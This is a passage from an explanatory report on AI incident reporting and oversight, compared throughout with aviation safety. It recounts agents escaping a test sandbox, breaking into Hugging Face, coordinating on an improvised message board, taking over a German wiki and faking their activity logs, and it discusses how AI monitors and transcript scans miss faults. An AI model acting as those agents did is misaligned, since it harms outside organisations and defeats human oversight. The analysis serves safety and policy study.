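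This is reassuring, but four incidents are too few to show how many the scan would miss. Suppose it catches each such incident with probability s, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all four is

s⁴

Setting this equal to 5% gives s ≈ 0.47, so a scan that missed slightly more than half of all such break-ins would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about them when it designed the scan, so they may have been easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of failure.

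The results of a search also depend on its criteria. Anthropic published the results of the large scan on 9 September and discovered the false police tip 19 days later. The two findings are consistent, because the company considers the tip much less serious than the break-ins. But it would have been wrong to conclude from the scan that no model had done anything else troubling on the internet.

Anthropic deserves credit for keeping the records and going back through them. Because a transcript preserves nearly everything a model wrote, it can be searched later for a newly discovered kind of error, whereas an airline can do this with an old flight only if the recorders captured the relevant data. But searching old records is a poor substitute for noticing a failure as it happens. A congressional letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, asked for a second time whether anyone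 had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who was responsible for checking the logs. According to the letter, Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed the question.

The detection times are also biased towards faults that were found quickly. In December 2026, a list of known faults can include one from October only if someone found it within two months. Statisticians call this right truncation, and it usually makes the average delay among known cases shorter than the average among all cases. When Anthropic disclosed its first three break-ins on 30 July, the one from January was not included because no one had found it yet.

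Counting disclosures does not correct for any of this. Anthropic has disclosed many failures, but it has also searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. A company that has disclosed none may have safer models, or may not have looked. Disclosure can also lead to government demands. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the visa applications prompted a new White House task force to tell AI companies to report and fix such behaviour immediately.

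Companies could estimate how many faults they miss by planting some. A small team could make a test version of a model slightly worse in a way that nobody would complain about, such as giving subtly wrong drug doses in simulated conversations, and see whether the staff who monitor it notice. If the staff found 12 of 20 planted faults, the company could estimate that it catches about 60% of faults of that kind. If they typically took ten weeks to find one, a one-day rollout would give users almost no protection from such faults.

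## Whether AI incident reporting works like airline reporting

Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records and chose to disclose them. Aviation depends less on such choices, because pilots can report problems to NASA, and the NTSB investigates crashes. Companies and governments are now building reporting schemes for AI. When OpenAI's agents breached the company Hugging Face in July 2026, the incident tested several of these schemes and showed that they required little.

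The oldest schemes are public databases. The AI Incident Database is based on the ideas that companies repeat mistakes because nobody keeps a shared record of AI failures, and that aviation is safe because it archives its accidents. But CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that such databases rely mainly on press reports. They can therefore record a failure only after someone has made it public. Such a database would have included the crash of TWA Flight 514 but probably not the United crew's earlier near miss.

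Researchers have proposed fuller systems. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, drew on other industries to recommend combining mandatory and voluntary reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and counted both harmful events and near misses as incidents. It found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The definition determines what a company may leave unreported.

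### Who knew about the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards and confined the agents to computers that were supposed to have no open internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and 700 of them joined the attack.

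Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI's security staff received an alert about suspicious activity, and the next day they connected it to the intrusion. The company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson said OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

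OpenAI had an earlier chance to catch the problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the board. Their staff rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the board, but agents soon built another after staff restarted the tests.

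The breach came about six weeks after the first sighting, roughly as long as the TWA crash came after United's near miss. Unlike United's warning, which failed to reach another airline, OpenAI's failed to reach other people in the same company.

### Why California's threshold was not met

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to notify the Governor's Office of Emergency Services of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, the developer has 24 hours to tell the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the emergency office, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold".

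The law mostly covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the breach did neither. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model can be reportable even if no one is injured, but only outside an evaluation.

Legislators had chosen a high threshold for reporting. They limited a requirement to report hacking to cases where physical harm occurred, while New York's bill at the time also covered potential harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*. They also dropped independent audits. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. The emergency office replies that SB 53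 was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

There is a good reason to exempt some test results from incident reporting. Developers run tests to provoke dangerous behaviour, and if they had to report it every time they succeeded, a company that tested thoroughly would look worse than one that barely tested. But this reason no longer applies once agents reach another company's computers. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that aviation's independent investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

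Leaving out near misses also deprives the state of its earliest warnings. If the sighting in late May had been reportable within 15 days, California would have heard about it by mid-June, about a month before the breach. Even if officials had not understood the report, the team that saw the message board would have had to tell someone responsible for reporting, who might have warned the leaders who later restarted the tests.

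OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The state's attorney general has announced an investigation into the breach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published in November, reports that California is still working out how to implement the law, including how to sort the incident information it receives. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

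A federal bill would leave much the same gap. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the breach as an example. The bill would require developers to report loss of control, among other events. But it would exempt events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### What the EU did and did not require

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in the administration of justice, to report serious incidents to national authorities. This duty does not yet apply. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the new start dates for the high-risk rules as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It also lists the guidance on reporting as a draft.

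Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which already applies, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must analyse the root cause and include any related patterns it has noticed, which may include near misses, but it does not have to report a near miss that did not lead to an incident.

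Lawyers and analysts disagree about whether these duties covered the Hugging Face breach. Küsters thinks they probably did not, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved and was apparently already on the market. If the duty to report depends on which models happened to be involved in an attack, it is a poor way to learn about dangerous tests.

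OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU did not require an independent investigation or require the company to share the lessons with other developers.

A less harmful incident exposed another gap in reporting. In 2026, OpenAI's agents occupied a dormant German wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, mostly to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers found them. OpenAI later filed a report with the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report. No deadline clearly applied, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm. In a third case, known as RubyGems, the Commission knew of the incident but had received no formal report, according to a spokesperson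 quoted in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, after the breach, and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

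### Two voluntary schemes

On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) presented a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) and cited NASA's reporting system as a model. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat helped write it for the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of more than 120 organisations.

Members would report when an AI system enters another organisation's systems without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* gives the timetable:

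- tell affected organisations as soon as possible;
- send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days;
- publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days, when appropriate;
- report on repairs within 90 days.

The draft would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would also close the testing loophole, because a member would have to report an incident even if it believed that the environment was simulated. But the draft was only a request for comments, and it would bind only those who joined. Frontier developers already had an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, and Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how they used that agreement.

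SAFE's designers also combine incident reporting with accident investigation, which American aviation keeps apart. NASA's reporting system isn't meant for accidents, which the NTSB investigates separately. But the Linux Foundation describes NASA's system as a way to analyse accidents, and an Nvidia executive, Justin Boitano, links it to flight recorders. A company may be less candid with SAFE if SAFE also expects it to publish an account of its failure a month later.

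In October 2026, NIST (technical standards), NSA (electronic intelligence) and CISA (cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the US government's term for advanced AI. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The agencies recommend notifying affected parties and the government, and sharing information publicly.

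Their definitions fit the recent cases better than California's. A control incident occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's limits on them or its means of human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The incident counts even if it happens during a test or affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

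By these definitions, the breach was a control incident, and the message board in May very probably was too. If a monitor had stopped an agent as it was about to use an open route to the internet, that would have been a near miss.

The White House wants something firmer than voluntary practices. Hoefer reports that in October its AI task force put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed sharing incident information as future work.

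| | US aviation | California's SB 53 | EU, Article 55 | SAFE draft | US practices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Pilots, controllers and other staff, voluntarily | Leading developers, by law | Providers of the most capable models, by law | Members | Developers, voluntarily |
| Near misses | Yes, a main purpose | Mostly not | Only as background to a serious incident | Some | Yes |
| Recipient | NASA, which cannot punish | State emergency office | AI Office, which can seek fines | An industry-led exchange | Affected parties, government and the public |
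| Protection | Anonymity and limited immunity | For some employees | A report is not an admission of wrongdoing | Confidentiality, no legal protection | No legal immunity |
| Independent investigation | NTSB, after accidents | Not required | Not required | Joint analysis by the exchange | Outside auditors recommended |
| Lessons published | Yes | No public notice of each incident required | No routine sharing required | Where appropriate | Recommended |
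| Status | Running since 1976 | In force since January 2026 | Enforceable since August 2026 | Published for comment in August 2026 | Published in October 2026 |

### Who should receive the reports

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official with a commercial pilot's licence, once reported himself to NASA. He had flown into airspace he had been told to avoid, after another radio call drowned out part of an instruction. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he argues that he could be honest because NASA was a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the outcome. Companies would run SAFE, with governments as "non-controlling observers", so reports would not go to a body like NASA.

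Accascina wants public institutions, such as the OECD and UN bodies, to help define AI incidents and spread the lessons. He doesn't want governments to take over the reporting system, and he grants that industry builds faster. The public institutions would have no veto and no access to individual reports, which would stay confidential. The lessons would be public by default, and a company could not decide alone that publishing them was unsafe. He also wants this settled at the start. The American government began to hand the internet's naming system to a private-sector body in 1998, and he reckons the arrangement took until 2016 to gain the international legitimacy it needed.

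He has identified a weakness in SAFE, and the EU's system has the opposite one. A company that reports to the AI Office is reporting to the body that can punish it, which American pilots avoid by writing to NASA. NIST may be the closest equivalent to NASA for AI, because it has technical expertise and doesn't regulate AI companies. It would need staff to analyse the reports and a rule that stopped other agencies from using them to punish the sender.

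### A pilot's immunity and a company's

In a comment on Accascina's article, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, objected that pilots report incidents because they receive limited immunity for doing so. He thought it would be hard to persuade lawmakers or voters to offer AI companies the same protection after a summer of escaped agents. Accascina called this a "very good point" and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

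The objection is stronger than Flores made it. When the FAA forgives a pilot who flew 300 feet too low, it gives up only its own penalty. An AI company reports on a product that may have harmed other people, and full immunity would take away those people's right to compensation. Under such a rule, Hugging Face might have lost its claim against OpenAI because OpenAI had filed a report. Pilots don't get immunity for accidents or crimes, so a company that asked for it after a breach would be asking for more than pilots get.

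*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* offers a narrower answer, proposing safe harbours that protect companies from liability arising from their participation in reporting, though not necessarily from liability for the incident itself. Lawmakers could, for example, bar plaintiffs from using a report as evidence but let them sue using other evidence. American law already treats the NTSB's accident reports this way in suits for damages.

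Such a rule would address the fear that Hoefer describes. A candid report states what failed, what engineers knew and when, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another developer. The EU's assurance that a report is no admission of wrongdoing is weaker, because it doesn't stop anyone from using the facts in the report. The same proposal also includes a financial incentive. Developers would pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in stages as long as they took part in good faith.

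Lawmakers could also avoid much of the argument by protecting employees first. An engineer who notices something odd resembles a pilot more closely than her company does. SB 53 protects some employees who speak up, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. To be protected, employees must also believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose what the California Legislature calls a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw agents leaving each other notes in May might have found it strange without believing either. A confidential form for reporting only what she saw would have suited her much better, and would not have required anyone to forgive OpenAI.

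### Radar and model logs

Flores also objected that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft on radar even if its pilot reports nothing, while a body that depends on AI companies' reports has no such independent view. He gave the example of ROME, an agent that escaped during training at the Chinese company Alibaba. A cloud firewall caught it, and the team at first mistook its activity for an ordinary security incident.

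Visibility affects the value of immunity too. Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company R in lawsuits, delays and lost customers. Hiding it would cost S if someone else exposed it, and the chance of exposure is q. A company that considered only its own expected costs would report if

R < qS

For a pilot, immunity brings R, the expected loss from reporting, close to zero, and radar or a controller may make q, the chance that others discover an unreported error, substantial. For an AI company, R can be large and q small. The EU can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks at most €600 million. If outsiders would discover only one in 20 hidden failures, the expected fine for silence is at most €30 million, and a major lawsuit prompted by a report could cost more. A safe harbour lowers R, but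 if q is almost zero, even a very large fine gives a company little reason to report.

Outsiders can see some evidence of an incident when an agent touches other people's computers. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, and researchers could read the posts on the German wiki. Near misses inside a company's own network would give the earliest warning, but they may leave no trace anywhere else.

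The necessary records often exist. Boitano compares the software around an agent, which can log everything the agent does, to a flight recorder. The comparison works well for the data, but air crash investigators can examine a recorder without the airline's permission.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, depended on OpenAI's permission. Mission Local reports that their investigation covered 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. Their report could therefore explain much about the agents' behaviour but little about the managers' decisions. After the collision at Washington, by contrast, the NTSB could examine why the FAA had left the helicopter route in place.

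### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published seven recommendations in September 2026 for fixing the American state and EU rules. Each addresses a weakness that the recent incidents exposed.

1. Make near misses reportable. An event like the sighting in late May could then reach a regulator before anyone suffered harm.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would remove the exemption that helped to keep the Hugging Face breach outside SB 53.
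3. Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Investigators could then ask the questions that METR and Redwood Research agreed not to ask.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something. Hugging Face knew that an automated attacker had entered its systems several days before anyone could name the developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve. Anthropic found its older break-ins only because it had kept the transcripts.
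6. Try out safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. GovAI suggests a pilot scheme, which would let lawmakers see whether companies reported more before they made the protection permanent.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and spread the lessons across the industry. The NTSB can only criticise the FAA for a poor response, so this would go further than its powers do.

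Regulators would have to set the threshold for near misses carefully, because developers run enormous numbers of automated tests and a rule that covered every blocked action could produce more reports than regulators could review. NASA can handle its reports partly because a person decided each event was worth describing. Regulators could ask for individual reports when an agent gets past a control or reaches an outside system, and for monthly counts of blocked attempts. A company that suddenly recorded ten times as many blocked attempts would have to explain why, even if no attempt had yet succeeded.

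## Many users of one shared model

Incident reports usually begin with one person noticing that something went wrong. This is a weak starting point for a model with hundreds of millions of users, because the same fault produces different symptoms for different people. Neither airlines nor NASA had quite this problem. Aircraft of one type also share a design, but when it fails, their pilots face much the same emergency.

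Training might leave one version of a model with a tendency to misread decimal commas, so that it sometimes reads 1,5 as 15. A nurse in Munich could then get a dose ten times too high and an accountant in Paris a wrong total, while an engineer in Chicago, who writes decimals with a point, would never see the fault. If the nurse asked again, she might get the right answer, because the model picks each word partly at random from the likely ones. The accountant might switch on a calculator tool that hides the error. Saved memories of earlier conversations also change the answers, and during a staged rollout two colleagues may be using different versions without knowing it. Each person who sees the error could reasonably attribute it to chance.

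Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one shared fault causes many failures. It is dangerous partly because it defeats backups. A second engine protects an aircraft if the first breaks down, but not if both have bad fuel. Similarly, having the model check its own doses gives a hospital little protection if the model misreads the comma both times.

### What a million conversations are worth

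Education researchers have a simpler version of the same problem. They can't count 500 students in 20 seminar groups as 500 independent results, because students in the same group tend to do well or badly together. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the standard correction, which depends on the size of the groups and on r, the correlation between results within a group. In practice, r is mostly between 0 and 0.20.

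The same correction works for conversations with a model. Let each of n conversations go wrong with probability p. If they are independent, the observed share of failures has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. If every pair has correlation r, the variance grows to

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r)

because each conversation now varies partly in step with the n − 1 others. Dividing n by the second factor gives the effective sample size:

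n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For a million conversations with r = 0.01, the denominator is about 10,000, so they carry about as much information on the failure rate as 100 independent conversations. Collecting a billion more would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/r, which is 100 here.

| Conversations | Effective number if r = 0.0001 | If r = 0.01 | If r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
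| 100 | 99 | 50 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 99 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 10 |

An ordinary fault can produce a correlation of 0.01. Suppose that one version in a hundred has a fault that spoils 1% of its conversations, and that the other versions never fail. Averaged over all versions, one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong. But if a conversation goes wrong, that version must be faulty, so the next conversation with it has a 1% chance of going wrong too. This makes r about 0.01.

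Someone who watches a million conversations with one version will then see either no failures or about 10,000. In 99 cases out of 100 she will see none, and she will conclude from the rule of three that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, although the average across versions is 100 in a million.

An observer's record of one version is still accurate for that version, so it is much more useful to a customer who uses that version than to a regulator who has to judge the next one.

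Even a very long record is no evidence against a fault whose trigger has not yet occurred, such as the shuttle's undiscovered software errors. Someone who thought before release that there was a 10% chance of such a fault should still think so after a billion conversations without a failure. The Airbus A320's solar-radiation fault was also of this kind. It affected over half the global A320-family fleet, according to The National (2025), and all of those jets had been flying passengers. To find such a fault in advance, developers have to create the unusual condition that triggers it.

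### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

Some faults appear under ordinary conditions, but so rarely that a normal test will miss them. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to estimate how often a new model will misbehave. OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's answer, has the new model write another, and counts the bad answers. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) because most safety tests cover too few situations and models can usually recognise them as tests. Replayed conversations largely avoid the second problem. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated traffic and 5.4% of real traffic as a test, compared with almost all of some traditional tests.

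Before it released GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour. It also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models, and the whole study used about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, though some errors were far larger. This is good evidence that a developer can predict common failures before release. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, a fault at that rate would appear about 12,500 times a day.

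Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method that relies on public data. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, the predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. On a companion page, OpenAI reports that 95% of the WildChat predictions were within about a factor of eleven of the real rate.

Predicting rarer failures requires extrapolation. A query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one when repeated thousands of times. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the chance of a harmful answer for each query in a small test set and looked at how that chance grew among the riskiest queries.

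If the chance of a harmful answer is written as 10⁻ᵏ, a smaller k means a riskier query. The method assumes that k for the worst query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries rises tenfold. If the worst of 100 queries has a chance of one in a million (k = 6) and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (k = 4), then k has fallen by a third. Two more tenfold increases in queries would bring k to about 1.8, so the worst of 100,000 queries should produce a harmful answer about one time in 60. In practice, Jones and colleagues transform the chances for the ten riskiest queries, fit a straight line to the results and extend it.

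The forecasts were tested on four Claude models, using requests for instructions about 19 dangerous substances. Each forecast used at most 1,000 queries to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual result 72% of the time and were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries, was too low 72% of the time. When the forecasts used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten.

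That is impressive for such a small test, but 90,000 queries are only about three seconds of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025. Jones and colleagues did not test forecasts for more than a thousand times as many queries as they started with. Their test queries also came from the same source as the queries they were forecasting, whereas real users may ask things that no test included.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, took real user prompts that WildChat marks as toxic and forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, which they chose for its large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. The danger is greatest when users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks, because the riskiest prompts in the test are then a poor guide to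 the riskiest ones in use.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecast. They fine-tuned models so that a line drawn from the worst results in a small set of inputs would better predict the worst results in a large set. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made the worst cases safer. On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version of the training that makes smaller changes to the model typically cut the squared error by a factor of only about three. The idea is promising, but they have tried it only on fairly small language models.

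Another method works well when the tester already knows which query to worry about. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes making an unsafe version of a model, sampling harmful answers from it, and weighting each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. With 500 samples, the tester can estimate the probability of a harmful answer even when it is around one in 10,000. With 500 plain samples, the tester would have only a 5% chance of seeing such an answer even once. However, the method doesn't help the tester discover that decimal commas need testing.

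### Would several models fail separately?

Using several models is an obvious remedy for a shared fault, but it helps less if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often they do, comparing the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and of 349 models to about 12,000. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. For the 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

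Models from the same company made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This may be partly because good models get only difficult or misleading questions wrong. Even so, a customer who buys two of the best models to check each other will catch fewer mistakes than if their errors were unrelated.

Newer results suggest that models from different families still tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. The formula for effective sample size gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models like these could not raise it above about 2.6. All nine were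 wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli found that some items being hard for everyone explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall in accuracy.

An average correlation can also hide the worst cases. If three models are each wrong on half of all questions and err independently, all three are wrong on an eighth of the questions. But the questions could instead fall into four equal groups, with all three models failing on the first group and a different model failing alone on each of the others. Each model is still wrong half the time, and each pair is still wrong together a quarter of the time, so the correlation between any two is zero. Yet all three fail together on a quarter of the questions, twice as many as before.

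Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model based on correlations between pairs of language models predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key could make every model appear to fail on the same problem. But the plausible range for the shared failure rate, 3.0% to 8.1%, is above the prediction. Chen found a similar excess in computer code, which he graded by running it.

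These correlations matter for safety monitoring because AI companies use models to check other models. Anthropic, for example, had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for break-ins. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate the answers of less accurate models, because a judge accepts errors it would make itself. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company. A company that relies on a model as a reviewer should have people, or a very different system, check a random sample of the transcripts the reviewer cleared.

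Researchers who study decisions about people call reliance on a single system "algorithmic monoculture". According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off when all adopt it. Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs and 20 employers, each of which interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

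Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so error may not explain the whole gap. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that monoculture raises the risk of shutting the same people out everywhere, and warns against condemning it by a quick analogy with farming. Monoculture is also partly defensible in hiring, because an employer that wrongly rejects one applicant usually gives the job to another. This defence is much weaker for safety, because nobody else gains when one model gives the wrong dose to everyone who asks.

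### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In August and September 2025, users of Claude complained that its answers had become worse, but they disagreed about how. According to Anthropic's explanation in *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), the model's weights were sound, but three separate faults in the systems that run them had overlapped, and each affected different users.

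The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's systems started sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The peak was 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and below 0.0004% on Google's. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first message was misrouted was likely to have the next one misrouted too, while a colleague might notice no problem.

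The second fault, which started on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code. The third came from software that prepares the model to run on one type of chip, and it sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and probably some requests to two other models.

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers worked around a related problem, and the workaround happened to hide this third, deeper fault. In late August 2025 they removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause, and the fault appeared. The eight months of normal answers had been no evidence that it was absent. Even after it appeared, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

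Anthropic took about a month to correct the first fault. Its tests had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. The company also had no clear way to link complaints to recent changes in its systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's change in load. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the faults created "a confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause".

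Detailed reports from users still helped Anthropic isolate the faults, according to its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025). The company promised more sensitive tests and began running quality checks continuously on the live service. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, thought it should have relied more on small tests of individual parts of the software, a view similar to Feynman's advice about engines.

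Much the same thing happened again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes in products built around the model:

- On 4 March the company reduced how long Claude Code reasons by default. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March a faulty update began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after every turn in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It made Claude forgetful, and Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
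- On 16 April the company added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. The deletion fault had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. So the better testing that followed the 2025 faults had not solved the problem, although the later faults were in a different layer of the system. None of the six is known to have caused serious harm. They are worrying mainly because a fault that made dangerous advice slightly more likely could spread just as unevenly through the same systems, and would probably bring fewer complaints than bad code.

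### The Boeing 737 MAX

The nearest case in aviation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Every 737 MAX had this weakness. According to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, and two crashes less than five months apart, off Indonesia and in Ethiopia, killed 346 people.

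No single pilot or small airline could have measured the danger of the 737 MAX. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* gives an unofficial estimate of two catastrophic accidents per million flights, compared with one in 10 million for the previous 737. At the MAX's estimated rate, an aircraft making five flights a day would take about 270 years, on average, to have such an accident.

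Two crashes were enough to show that something was wrong with the 737 MAX. If it had been as safe as its predecessor, it would have had about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one crash in a million flights, but only about a 1 in 200 chance of two or more. On those figures alone, the first crash could have been bad luck, but the FAA had better evidence than the number of crashes. According to FlightGlobal, the FAA estimated in an analysis completed on 3 December 2018 that the flaw, if uncorrected, could cause up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the FAA had also concluded that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly within ten seconds. The head of the FAA later told Congress that the agency kept the aircraft flying because it believed new instructions for pilots were enough, according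 to Aerospace America.

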